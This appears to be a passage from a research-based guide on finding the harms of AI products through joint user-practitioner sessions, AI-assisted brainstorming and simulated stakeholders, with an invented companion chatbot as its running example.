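| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights they could ignore | No | No | 102.67 |
| Working alone | No | No | 106.00 |

Having to wait for a turn to speak roughly halved the number of ideas, while hearing the others made no significant difference. Talk filled only 73% of the ordinary sessions, so the groups weren't short of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so they may stop having new ones while they wait to say the old ones. People may also relax when somebody else is talking. The exact figures are unreliable because each condition had only three sets of students. However, *Beyond Productivity Loss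 in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), which looks back on three decades of research, also names this waiting, known as *production blocking*, as the major cause of the loss.

In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, 48 schoolboys discussed relations between Germans and foreign workers, either alone or together. Those working alone had more good ideas, not just more ideas, because the average quality was about the same in both cases. When the boys expected the researchers to assess each person's work, four working alone produced an average of 13.33 good ideas, compared with 3.00 for a group of four.

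The students presumably knew much the same things about unemployment, so none of them needed one fact from someone else the way Salieri's engineer did. The experiments measure what is lost when people take turns talking, but not the main benefit a joint session is supposed to bring.

### Being judged

Fear of judgement also makes people hold back. In Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, and others that a video of them would be shown in psychology classes. Students who expected no judgement averaged 62.67 ideas for improving life in the suburbs, compared with 31.33 for those who thought judges were rating them and 36.50 for those who expected other students to see the video. The number of ideas also fell on the other three topics.

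In a third experiment, with 64 students, fear of judgement lowered output only when people expected the researchers to assess them individually. Whether they worked alone or in a group mattered far more, explaining over 70% of the variation. Diehl and Stroebe concluded that fear was a minor cause of the loss in groups. They also noted that fellow members may not be very frightening, because the rules of brainstorming forbid criticism. A teenager describing her nights with Salieri to the people who built it has more reason to worry, because they can tell her she has misunderstood the product.

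Deference to experts could make this worse. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1969 experiment in which Collaros and Anderson told some people that everyone else in their group had brainstormed before. These people reported feeling inhibited and produced the fewest ideas, while those who heard nothing about experience produced the most. If made-up experience of brainstorming can have that effect, an engineer's real knowledge of the system might have a larger one.

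Diehl and Stroebe also suggested that this result may have occurred because people thought the others would have better ideas, so their own weren't needed. The two explanations call for different responses from a facilitator. Reassurance might help a user afraid of looking foolish, but a user who thinks the engineers already know everything needs to hear that they don't know when she deletes her messages.

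### Talking about what everyone knows

Even confident people may leave out information the others need. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four American university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. The other two each had four good and four bad, and the rest of the information about all three was neutral.

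In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of the groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members read the same good ones. Each group still had all the information between its members, and the researchers had warned them that members might have different information. Only 18% of these groups chose A, and all seven that did had at least two members who already preferred him before the discussion.

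Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because the best answer appears only when people combine what they know. Groups miss it partly because of probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 20% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all eight people in a room has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.8⁸), while a fact known to one person has a 20% chance. Salieri's users and engineers all know that chatbots invent things, so they will almost certainly discuss that. They are much less likely to discuss the deleted messages, which only one of them knows about.

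Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies covering about 4,800 groups. Groups spent much more time on information that everyone had than on information that only one person had. The corrected correlation was 0.69, and equal time for both would have given a figure near zero. Groups whose members were less alike also tended to share less, though they had the most to gain from sharing. A meeting that brings together engineers and lonely teenagers risks the same problem.

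*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites another meta-analysis, of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members than when everyone had all of it. Bigger groups talked longer and spent a greater share of that time on what everyone knew. In an experiment in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the information that not everyone had.

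Familiarity may help a group use information that only some members have. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups evidence about a crime and asked them to identify the culprit. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when different members held the critical clues. A joint session usually combines colleagues from one company with users they have never met. If a team can hold two shorter meetings with the same people, the second may bring out more than the first.

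Listing harms differs from these experiments. The students had to agree on a single answer, and most started out preferring the wrong one, whereas a list can include everyone's harms without anyone giving way. The students' facts were also minor details they had read a few minutes earlier. A user who had a panic attack during an outage is unlikely to forget to mention it, but people do leave out dull details, such as the habit of deleting messages.

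### Defensiveness, secrecy and distress

Stasser and Titus argued that people in a discussion tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already prefer. An engineer who has spent a year working on Salieri's memory will have many such facts. If a user says that Salieri brought up her miscarriage while she was at work, he may reply that she could have turned the memory off. That may be true and useful to know later, but if it is the first thing he says, the other users learn that they will be corrected if they complain. His employer's interests may also encourage him to answer that way.

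Confidentiality is a concern for both groups. A company may not want to show end-users an unreleased product, or may ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A user who signs could be unsure whether she may tell a friend what upset her. She may also be telling personal stories to employees of a company that stores her conversations. Recording the session would let the team check her exact words but could make her less willing to speak.

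The people with the most relevant experience may also be the most hurt by describing it. Someone who relied on an AI companion while suicidal could tell Salieri's makers a great deal, but answering an engineer's questions about that time for two hours might harm her. If she breaks down, the other participants may stop mentioning anything painful. The session gives the company a better list of harms, but it may leave her upset, with little more than a gift card in return.

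Some researchers have decided against joint sessions because of these drawbacks. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) is about how platforms should warn crowdworkers of upsetting AI safety tasks, such as writing prompts meant to make a model produce violent content. Eleven crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three platform employees each met one researcher alone for about an hour. The researchers avoided joint workshops partly because workers might not feel safe criticising the people who give them work. When it was useful, they showed participants anonymised comments from earlier sessions so that the groups could respond to each other without meeting.

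These separate sessions revealed conflicts. Workers wanted protection from harmful tasks as soon as they joined a platform, task designers wanted a large and varied pool of workers, and the platforms wanted to limit complaints and legal risk. Passing comments between groups can therefore bring out disagreements. This method might have worked for Salieri's user if the researcher had asked about habits as well as harms.

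### Mixed sessions in practice

Projects that sound like joint sessions often kept the groups apart. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes a series of workshops on fairness in AI hiring that aimed to connect AI practitioners with people affected by AI. But 14 practitioners attended one workshop, and young people attended two others, with four and 11 participants. The young people were roughly 18 to 35, and none were supposed to be AI experts.

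In the smaller youth workshop, participants examined ARIA, an invented hiring tool, and wrote down what specific people should do to make it fairer. The suggestions Munarini quotes include letting candidates take the same interview in different formats and having platforms explain how a game measures their ability to learn. A recruiter or developer could have told them which of these ARIA could already do. Munarini intended to publish a full analysis separately, so this account covers how to run a workshop in more detail than which harms the two groups noticed.

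Ten people registered for Munarini's session, but only one was there at the start. Three more arrived within 40 minutes, two of whom hadn't registered. Nobody was paid, and Munarini couldn't send reminders because the registration form didn't ask for email addresses. With so few people, she replaced the planned group exercises with one long conversation, which she thought made it easier for participants to talk about their own lives. One of them later volunteered to help run the next session.

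*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to help people without AI expertise audit AI systems. The researchers held three two-hour workshops about SPARRA, a system that predicts a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in Scotland within the next year. Healthcare professionals use the predictions, so patients are affected by the system but don't use it. The researchers chose 12 people from 96 applicants, aged 20 to 74, and prioritised marginalised groups. They paid participants £40 per workshop. Ten of the 12 returned for the second workshop and nine for the third. The researchers do not mention any of SPARRA's developers among the participants.

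The participants identified seven harms, after the organisers had combined similar ones. They were most worried that people with little access to resources would get inaccurate scores and therefore late diagnoses. This possible harm is important, but the participants then spent considerable time on measures, some of which couldn't be calculated. For example, they wanted to compare scores using patients' income or employment status, which SPARRA doesn't use and the underlying data don't include. One of SPARRA's developers could have told them this immediately and perhaps suggested something else to measure.

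Twenty people took part in the Montréal workshops described in *Co-Producing AI* (2025), which ran for four three-hour sessions in 2024. Nine were mainly researchers, six were industry practitioners and five were civil-society advocates. They discussed how to make AI development more ethical in general, so the sessions didn't test whether they could find one product's harms together. No one attended specifically as an end-user, although advocates may know a lot about the people they work with. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same workshops, explains that the analysis didn't compare what the three groups said, so it is impossible to tell which ideas, if any, depended on having them in the same room.

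*Queering the Audits* (2026), another participatory audit, focused on queer communities. Its 16 participants, all recruited at one conference, had 30 minutes to analyse case studies inspired by existing AI systems. The researchers call the workshop a proof of concept. They didn't run a non-participatory audit of the same systems, so they can't show that the participants found harms that a technical audit would miss. They also want to find out whether people without technical backgrounds would identify comparable harms.

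*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) cites the Situate AI Guidebook, a toolkit that researchers co-designed to help different stakeholders discuss a proposed public-sector system at an early stage. A meeting at that point could still lead an agency to drop the idea. But the toolkit's existence doesn't show that a frontline worker and a developer find more harms when they use it together.

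*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, reports that such tools can help technical and non-technical staff agree faster and reach decisions they can act on when both groups help design them. These staff usually share an employer, unlike users and practitioners. Fast agreement is also a doubtful advantage when the aim is to find harms, because a group can agree on the wrong answer, as most of Stasser and Titus's groups did when choosing a candidate.

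No study appears to directly compare joint and separate sessions about the same AI system. A fair comparison would randomly assign users and practitioners to meet together, to meet separately, or to meet separately with a researcher carrying comments between them, with the same total hours of participants' time for each arrangement. Judges who didn't know which arrangement each suggested harm came from could then count the real harms found in each, especially those that required knowledge from both groups. For now, the argument for joint sessions relies on a plausible mechanism, while most of the evidence against them comes from experiments with students.

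### Matching remedies to problems

To reduce production blocking, Diehl and Stroebe recommended having people develop ideas alone and then evaluate them together. They cite Street, who found in 1974 that groups of three produced more ideas when each person wrote down their own than when they dictated them to one member. They also cite a 1972 experiment by Bouchard, in which groups produced more ideas when members took turns in a fixed order and said "pass" if they had nothing to add. Having to wait causes blocking, so turns probably work best after everyone has silently written down their ideas and no longer has to remember them.

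Structure can also help people share what only they know. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 13 sets of results and found that groups shared more information when their discussions were more structured, with a corrected correlation of 0.41. Structure could mean telling people to share information, warning them to discuss all of it before deciding, or using a format that ensured everyone took part.

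| Problem | Remedy | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to speak | Silent writing before any talk | Experiments by Diehl and Stroebe and by Street, using students or small groups |
| A few people dominate | Round-robin turns, with the right to pass | Bouchard's experiment found more ideas |
| Common knowledge crowds out the rest | A structured discussion that asks for what only one person knows | Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found more sharing with structure |
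| Deference to experts | Time for users alone first, and no job titles until all the notes are up | Collaros and Anderson showed that the problem exists but didn't test this remedy |
| Defensiveness | An independent facilitator who makes practitioners ask questions before they explain | A sensible precaution that these studies didn't compare with the alternative |
| Secrecy | An invented product, and limited recording | Munarini used both without testing their effect |
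| Distress and lost time | Fair pay, milder examples and the right to withdraw | Ethical protections, whatever they do to the list of harms |

Pay might improve attendance, but the workshops can't prove it. Munarini's second youth session was also unpaid, yet 11 people came. She thought holding it as part of a larger event had helped. *Worker Discretion Advised* paid participants $30 for about an hour and let them leave at any point without penalty. It also replaced hateful text with a label marking where an example would go. Salieri's team could do the same with messages about self-harm, since engineers can discuss how the system should respond without reading the worst one aloud.

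Using an invented product protects company secrets, but it can keep relevant details out of the discussion. An engineer who can talk only about a fictional companion may never mention that the real safeguard reads the last 50 messages. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, company policy stopped some participants from describing their own tasks, so the researchers showed them four typical ones. A company that wants more from a joint session could reveal the few design choices that matter and keep the rest of the product private.

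Groups are still not good at producing ideas in general. In a review of the research, Stroebe and Diehl reported that even the most successful remedies for blocking only brought people in groups up to the level they would have reached alone. They attributed the popularity of group brainstorming to an "illusion of group effectivity," so a lively session isn't evidence of a good list. A company that only wants a longer list of harms could ask people to write at home. It needs them together to find the harms that take two people to notice, and should spend most of the shared time on those.

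### A half-day agenda

This agenda is for four users, four practitioners and a facilitator from outside the company. It takes 3 hours 45 minutes, compared with 1 hour 45 minutes for each of Govers and colleagues' design workshops, because the users need time by themselves.

| Time | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Users and the facilitator | Each user silently writes about an ordinary day and a bad day with an AI companion. They talk, then choose which notes the practitioners may see. |
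| 9:00 | Practitioners, in another room | Each silently writes what Salieri stores, when its safeguards act, and what the design assumes about users. |
| 9:45 | Everyone | Break. The facilitator puts up both sets of notes without names. |
| 10:00 | Everyone | A practitioner describes Salieri in plain language. People read the notes in silence and write what each one could lead to. |
| 10:30 | Two tables, each with two users and two practitioners | Each person in turn reads out one note or passes. Nobody replies until all the notes are out. |
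| 11:00 | Everyone | Break. |
| 11:15 | Pairs of one user and one practitioner | They compare a user's habit with one of the design's assumptions and write down any harm that could follow. They change partners halfway through. |
| 12:05 | Users and practitioners, apart | Each group adds anything its members didn't want to say in front of the other. |
| 12:20 | Everyone | Users correct the wording of the harms. The company names the person who will reply to them, and gives a date. |
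| 12:45 | Everyone | The session ends. The facilitator stays for half an hour in case anyone wants to talk. |

The agenda as a whole is untested. It uses pairs partly because, in Diehl and Stroebe's list of experiments, four of the five that used pairs found no loss from talking. A pair is also small enough for the engineer to ask the user what she does with her messages, and for the user to ask what happens when they are gone. The team could replace the pair work with one of the exercises for imagining failures, but should keep the silent writing that comes first.

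At the rate Di Campli San Vito and colleagues paid, each user would earn £75. Users should get the full amount even if they leave early, because otherwise withdrawing would cost them money. Before they arrive, they should also know who will be there, what the organisers will record and whether the company can connect their stories to their accounts. Under-18s need a youth worker with them, especially during the pair work.

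If a user's experiences are too painful to discuss with the company, the facilitator can run only the user part of the agenda and take the approved notes to the engineers. She should also bring the engineers' questions back. For example, if an engineer asks how often people delete their messages, she can ask the user the next day, and the user can answer without meeting the engineer.

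## AI assistance and simulated stakeholders

Joint sessions take hours, and participants often keep useful things to themselves. A language model can suggest harms in seconds, without the turn-taking or fear of an engineer's reaction that can keep participants quiet. Salieri's makers could use one to help the people at the session, for example by grouping their notes. They could also have it play people who aren't there, such as a user's father. A *simulated stakeholder* is a language model told to answer as a person in a given role. Grouping notes doesn't replace any participants, but the company could use a simulated father as an excuse not to invite a real one.

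Early tools mostly produced long lists. In *AHA! Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues combined common AI failures with the people each could affect and wrote a short vignette for each combination. Crowd workers and a language model then filled in possible harms. Five imagined uses of AI yielded 4,113 harms, and the two sources together gave more varied examples than either alone. Nine responsible-AI professionals said the tool showed them harms they doubted they would have found otherwise. But they disagreed about whether to read its list first or use it to check their own, and they noted that people might end up reviewing harms instead of imagining them.

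The list averages about 820 harms per use, which would take one person almost seven hours to read at 30 seconds each. Some later tools draw instead on documented events, which are easier to check. *RiskLens* describes BLIP, which summarises and categorises undesirable consequences of technology from online articles.

### An assistant for the whole team

Govers and colleagues studied when a team would welcome help from AI. In two workshops, 12 people brainstormed about Salieri without AI, then said what they would have liked AI to do. Some wanted an extra team member who contributed ideas. The researchers built one with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that posted an idea on the team's shared digital board every five to seven minutes. In three more workshops, 16 other people tried it and found the interruptions intrusive. One called the tool "patronising." If people can misjudge what they want from a brainstorming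 tool, Salieri's users may also misjudge which safeguards they would tolerate.

The final version of the tool responded only on request. A team could ask for a three-to-five-word hint about something missing from its board, or for a complete risk. It could also ask the tool to group its notes or find similar real incidents. Participants used the grouping consistently and valued the incidents, which included romance fraud with chatbots. They generally preferred to think of their own ideas first, and fewer than 25% of the ideas came directly from the AI.

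Teams mostly used the tool when they were stuck or short of time. One participant said that under pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said." A team that uses AI only in the last ten minutes should therefore add another ten to check its output.

Another participant worried that the tool was "teaching them not to think." Govers and colleagues take this seriously because they believe teams understand consequences by working them out. An engineer who realises for himself that deleted messages reset Salieri's safeguard will probably remember it the next time he changes the code, but he may forget it if he reads it as item 43 on a generated list.

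### What the assisted teams produced

The researchers tested the final tool in ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams discussed Salieri, using the Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping or free-form brainstorming. Four discussed ArcLight, an imagined medical system for monitoring kidneys and allocating transplants, using the Futures Wheel or Empathy Mapping. Each pairing of product and exercise had only two teams, one with AI assistance and one without.

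| | Salieri, with AI | Salieri, without | ArcLight, with AI | ArcLight, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| All ideas | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Govers and colleagues report that AI teams produced 48% more ideas about Salieri, which matches the table. They report 22% more for ArcLight, but the table shows 41%. The 22% figure matches the increase in benefits alone (33 against 27), so it may be a mistake.

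The row for risks is the most relevant to finding harms. AI teams came up with 20% more risks for Salieri and about 10% more, or four risks, for ArcLight. Half of their extra ideas about Salieri were benefits, and three-quarters of their extra ideas about ArcLight were mitigations. Those are useful, but a team could come up with many more of them and still miss the same harms.

Team size also complicates the comparison, because the AI teams had more people, especially for ArcLight. Per person, their advantage in total ideas falls to 39% for Salieri and 11% for ArcLight. Dividing by the number of people may overcorrect, since people in larger groups spend more time waiting to speak.

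The AI's own contributions may account for much of the remaining difference. If a quarter of the Salieri ideas had come directly from the tool, the people in those teams would have written about 12 each, almost the same as in the teams without AI. The actual share was lower than a quarter, so the tool may have prompted people to think of a few more ideas themselves.

Five people with legal or AI engineering jobs rated each idea. For Salieri, ideas from the AI teams scored higher on six of eight measures, including plausibility, likelihood and the severity of risks. Risks averaged 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility with AI and 3.56 without. Scores for novelty and uniqueness, the two measures of creativity, did not generally improve. For novelty, risks averaged 1.83 out of 3 with AI and 1.80 without. A team using AI could therefore expect a longer list of more convincing ideas, without the ideas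 being more novel.

Even the higher ratings may not be due to the AI. The three Salieri teams that used it produced 96 risks, but risks from the same team aren't independent tests of the tool. If one team included someone who writes unusually clear notes, all its ideas might score well. With only one team per combination, the researchers can't separate that person's effect from the AI's.

For ArcLight, the AI teams' risks were rated more specific to the product and their mitigations more effective, but most other ratings hardly differed. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. This is plausible because most people in the ArcLight workshops came from computing, and a transplant surgeon might have made better use of the same suggestions. The researchers used the best model available to them in mid-2025, and the newer models available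 in December 2026 may be more helpful on specialised subjects.

AI also changed how people felt about Salieri. On five-point scales, participants who had used AI were less anxious (1.77 against 2.47), more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03) and more comfortable recommending the product (2.74 against 1.97). One said the exercise had shown that "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks." But Salieri didn't exist, so no engineers were working to make it safer. A tool that quickly suggests a mitigation for every risk could reassure a team before anyone has built those mitigations.

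### Structured and free-form sessions

Govers and colleagues say that the structured exercises clearly did better than free-form brainstorming, which is why they left free-form out of the ArcLight workshops. Their detailed ratings support this for Empathy Mapping but not for the Futures Wheel. These are the ratings of Salieri's risks:

| Exercise | Plausibility (1–5) | Likelihood (1–7) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
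|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 3.72 | 4.63 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Empathy Mapping | 4.03 | 4.98 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 4.51 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 4.48 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 4.34 | 3.46 | 1.80 |

Plausibility falls with each ring of the wheel, as it should, because each step adds uncertainty. Low plausibility scores in the outer rings don't mean the exercise failed, since its purpose is to reach consequences that people wouldn't immediately expect.

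For ArcLight, the wheel produced more severe risks, averaging 3.95 in the first ring and 3.88 in the second, compared with 3.30 for Empathy Mapping. It may be easier to imagine a lonely person's feelings about a chatbot than a patient's feelings about an allocation system, whose worst effects may fall on people further down the waiting list. But with so few teams, the difference could also come from who was in them. Salieri's makers have some reason to start with Empathy Mapping, but it may not suit other companies' products.

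### Finding and ranking simulated stakeholders

In those workshops, AI mostly helped human participants. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, simulated a larger group of people to produce a starting list of risks for a human session. They tested the method on a companion chatbot.

Their method starts with the five general roles of developer, designer, decision-maker, end-user and regulator. For each, a language model lists other roles that are affected by the system or can influence it. It then does the same for the new roles, a process called *snowballing*, after the way researchers ask each interviewee to suggest others. The program merges roles with very similar descriptions and stops when no new roles appear or after a set number of rounds.

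The program then links each role to the ones it led to. It drops weak links and removes loops, so information flows in one direction. Each simulated stakeholder reads the risks that those directly before it suggested and adds its own. The researchers tried a strict hierarchy, random links and a *small-world network*, which has tight clusters with a few connections between them, like groups of friends linked by one or two people.

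The last step ranks the risks by the position of the roles that raised them. *Betweenness centrality* measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. For a role *v*, the standard formula is:

C(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from role *s* to role *t*, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The sum covers every pair of other roles connected by a path. A risk's score is the sum of the scores of all the roles that raised it.

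Suppose Salieri's network is a single chain from engineer to product manager to parent to school counsellor to teenager. The parent lies between four pairs of people, each pairing the engineer or product manager with the counsellor or teenager. The product manager and the counsellor each lie between three pairs, and the engineer and the teenager lie between none. A risk that only the teenager raises therefore scores zero, however serious it is, while a risk that the parent and the counsellor both raise scores 4 + 3 = 7.

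Real networks have more links, so a simulated teenager wouldn't always come last. But the measure ranks roles higher for connecting groups, and the person who gets hurt may not connect any. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a ranking is a value judgement. Ranking roles by their number of links, for example, favours widely recognised risks.

### Whether the simulated harms were new

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of their method with two simpler methods. In one, a single model wrote the list. In the other, several simulated stakeholders interacted without a designed network. The scores below are out of 5, and the combined score averages measures such as plausibility and severity.

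| Method | Combined score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Simulated group without a designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, only the five starting roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Random network, five roles plus snowballing | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, five roles plus snowballing | 3.99 | 3.48 |

All four network versions in the table rank risks by betweenness. The best one scored about 1.2 points higher on novelty than the single model and 0.5 higher than the simulated group. Having more simulated roles seems to account for most of that improvement and to matter more than how the roles are linked. With only the starting five roles, the small-world network scored barely higher on novelty than the single model. Snowballing added 1.12 points, while replacing random links with the small-world network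 added 0.26.

A more basic limitation of the novelty scores is that the evaluation counted only risks that appeared in both the practitioners' and the simulated sets. Zhou and colleagues started with 244 risks that 45 practitioners had written and five outside experts had rated. They found simulated risks with the same meaning for 108 of them, or 44%.

Every harm that counted as novel was therefore one that at least one practitioner had already written down. A high score means that the method recovered the more unusual harms on the practitioners' list. It can't show that the method found harms they had all missed. The method may well have found some, but the evaluation ignored simulated harms without a human match. It therefore also didn't penalise the method for nonsense, which is unlikely to match anything. A fairer test would mix all the simulated and human-written risks and have experts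 rate them without knowing where each came from.

The other 136 practitioner risks, 56% of the total, had no match in any version's output. If the company had run the simulation instead of the workshops, it might have missed these risks. Novelty also depends on who is judging. A simulated parent's warning about relying too heavily on a chatbot received the top novelty score of 5, although Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented the harm.

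The comparison between AI and people may not fully separate the two either. Zhou and colleagues say the practitioners' risks came from eight of Govers and colleagues' workshops, where teams started from a blank slate. But Govers and colleagues list only five chatbot workshops that ran without AI, so at least three of the eight probably had some AI help. All 45 practitioners also reported using AI companions, so their list reflects some experience as users.

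### Giving users a simulated list

Zhou and colleagues' second test involved end-users but no practitioners. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, and formed 11 teams of three or four. Half used chatbots several times a day. Each team read a short report about an AI companion and then made a Futures Wheel. Five randomly chosen teams received a report with risks from the practitioners' workshops, while the other six received one with the same number of simulated risks.

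Teams that started with simulated risks found another 21.1 on average, while the other teams found 15.6. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences. The whole difference came from later consequences. Teams that started with simulated risks averaged 8.7 in the second ring and 7.2 in the third, while the other teams averaged 5.2 in each.

This is the best evidence here that simulation can help users, because it measures what people did after reading the list. It suggests that a simulated list can lead users to follow consequences further than a list from practitioners does. For Salieri, for example, users might go from "people rely on it too much" to how that reliance affects those people's friendships.

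With only 11 teams, though, one or two unusually productive ones could account for much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues report no significance test. There are 462 ways to divide 11 teams into groups of five and six. If the researchers published each team's total, a reader could count how many of those divisions produce a gap at least as large as the reported one. If only a few did, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

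The reports also differed in wording. The practitioners' list included brief items such as "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively." The simulated one had fuller sentences, such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." Readers can more easily ask what happens next when a sentence already describes a cause and an effect. Rewriting the practitioners' risks in the same style might remove part of the difference.

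The totals also don't measure the quality of the additional risks, because in this test the researchers counted and categorised the risks but didn't rate them. Teams with the simulated list averaged 2.2 more risks about human–computer interaction, 3.2 more about society and the environment, and 3.5 more about failures of the AI system, but 0.5 fewer about privacy and security. Those differences add up to 8.4 extra risks, but the overall gap was 5.5. Unless some risks counted in more than one category, the other teams must also have averaged more risks in some category besides privacy and security, yet Zhou and colleagues say that was the only one where they did.

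Finally, every team received a list, so the study can't show whether the simulated risks helped the teams' thinking or the practitioners' risks hindered it. The practitioners' list also included a valuable warning that users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes. Teenagers on Reddit described that harm from experience, but it doesn't appear in the part of the simulated list that Zhou and colleagues published.

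### Breadth from agents, judgement from people

Fröhling and colleagues used simulation to look for *systemic risks*, which spread through society or its institutions. They had AI agents complete Futures Wheels for a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with assisted-dying services. Each wheel used six agents working separately, and each agent was given an attitude instead of a job or life situation: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were negative.

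The researchers ran the simulation 30 times for each product. The average wheel contained between 27 and 47 different risks, depending on the product. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople made wheels, each working alone. Without AI help, the experts as a group listed 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. When experts could ask for AI suggestions, their totals rose to between 23 and 32.

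Other experts, who didn't know whether people or agents had produced the risks, judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. For people working without AI, the share was usually 43% or less. This seems to contradict Govers and colleagues, who noticed that people's risks were more systemic than the AI's. The instructions probably explain the difference. Govers and colleagues' tool prompted the model for one specific, actionable risk in under ten words, while Fröhling and colleagues told their agents to end with a systemic consequence and gave them a definition. A team that wants to know how Salieri could change a whole school should ask for that directly.

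Asking for large consequences can also produce sweeping but uninformative ones. For the companion chatbot, the agents' risks included "widespread social unrest and instability." Seven specialists, whom the researchers call domain leaders, reviewed the agents' risks for the other three products and rejected some. They said data breaches could happen with any AI, "changes in family values" could mean almost anything, and griefbots were unlikely to cause the collapse of social cohesion. They still found the list broad, and several said it was easier to start from than a blank page.

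The leaders also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and nobody passed it on to the school or the police. Others thought of children grieving for a discontinued toy and of the electronic waste that millions of toys would create. The agents' output included almost no environmental effects with any of the three language models the researchers tried. Lay participants in earlier surveys also seldom mentioned them, so a company can't assume that AI will catch every risk its users miss.

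The toy example suggests why Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and people for judgement. Imagining a child confiding in a toy takes no special technology, but someone who knows how schools protect children will see that a toy has no way to report what it hears. The companion wasn't among the products the leaders reviewed, so Salieri's makers would need to consult their own specialists. The network, workshop and foresight studies share an author, Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs, so other research groups should try to repeat them.

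### Standing in for people who aren't there

British health researchers often consult panels of patients and members of the public. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* (2026) says these panels often consist of "frequent flyers," articulate people from majority groups who have time to attend. The scientific documents that panels receive can also be too dense for lay members to have any influence. The paper presents Panelyze, a system that simulates people from groups missing from these panels so that researchers can improve a study's design and materials before real people see them.

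Six random users may include nobody with limited English, and a simulation can at least remind Salieri's makers that such people exist. They can also use it to explore situations that would be cruel to recreate with a real person, such as a teenager asking for help during a crisis.

HTN's *New approach AI simulated demographically representative PPIE panels* (2025) reports some encouraging results from NHS Golden Jubilee, a Scottish hospital. Professionals who coordinate patient involvement rated AI feedback as comparable to that of human panels in relevance and value. Colin Berry, the hospital's director of research, said the aim was to expand access to human input without replacing it. But while coordinators can judge whether feedback sounds useful, they can't tell from reading it whether patients in groups missing from human panels would agree with it.

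Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, argue against treating simulated responses as a substitute for experience. Three of them work professionally in patient involvement, and the fourth is a member of the public. They say that language models flatten differences between cultures and repeat stereotypes from their training data, which may contain little about marginalised people. The groups that researchers most want to simulate may therefore be those that models portray worst.

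Zhou and colleagues share this concern and warn that simulated stakeholders could become "algorithmic caricatures." A prompt can make this worse. To generate a risk for a particular person, Govers and colleagues' tool prompted the model to describe how that person might be "specifically vulnerable or targeted" and to consider their demographics. For a woman of 75, that wording encourages an answer about scams or confusion, while a real woman of that age might be more annoyed that Salieri talks to her like a child.

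Some indirect evidence suggests that AI loses detail about smaller groups. The health charity Picker's *Lost in translation* (2026) examined how four AI systems described the findings of a 2024 survey of hospital inpatients in England. The systems generally got the main findings right and kept to the patient's perspective, but were less reliable on differences between groups of patients. Picker tested summaries, not role-play, so the result doesn't show how well AI can imitate a patient, but it does give a company reason to doubt a simulated minority patient more than a simulated average one.

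Lammons and colleagues' main objection would apply even if simulations were accurate. They say that researchers also learn from the effort of meeting people and being contradicted by them. If a group is missing because it doesn't trust the institution or can't afford to attend, a simulation makes the panel look complete without fixing either problem. They call this a "compelling route back to tokenism." The paper on Panelyze presents the tool as a first step towards better human involvement, but Lammons and colleagues doubt that organisations short of money will always go on to involve people better.

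They offer no figures on how often simulation has displaced real participants, so the size of this danger is unknown, but the incentive is clear enough. Once Salieri's makers have a polished page of worries from a simulated father, inviting a real one will seem redundant. Better models could strengthen this temptation, because an obvious caricature at least reminds people that they haven't consulted anyone.

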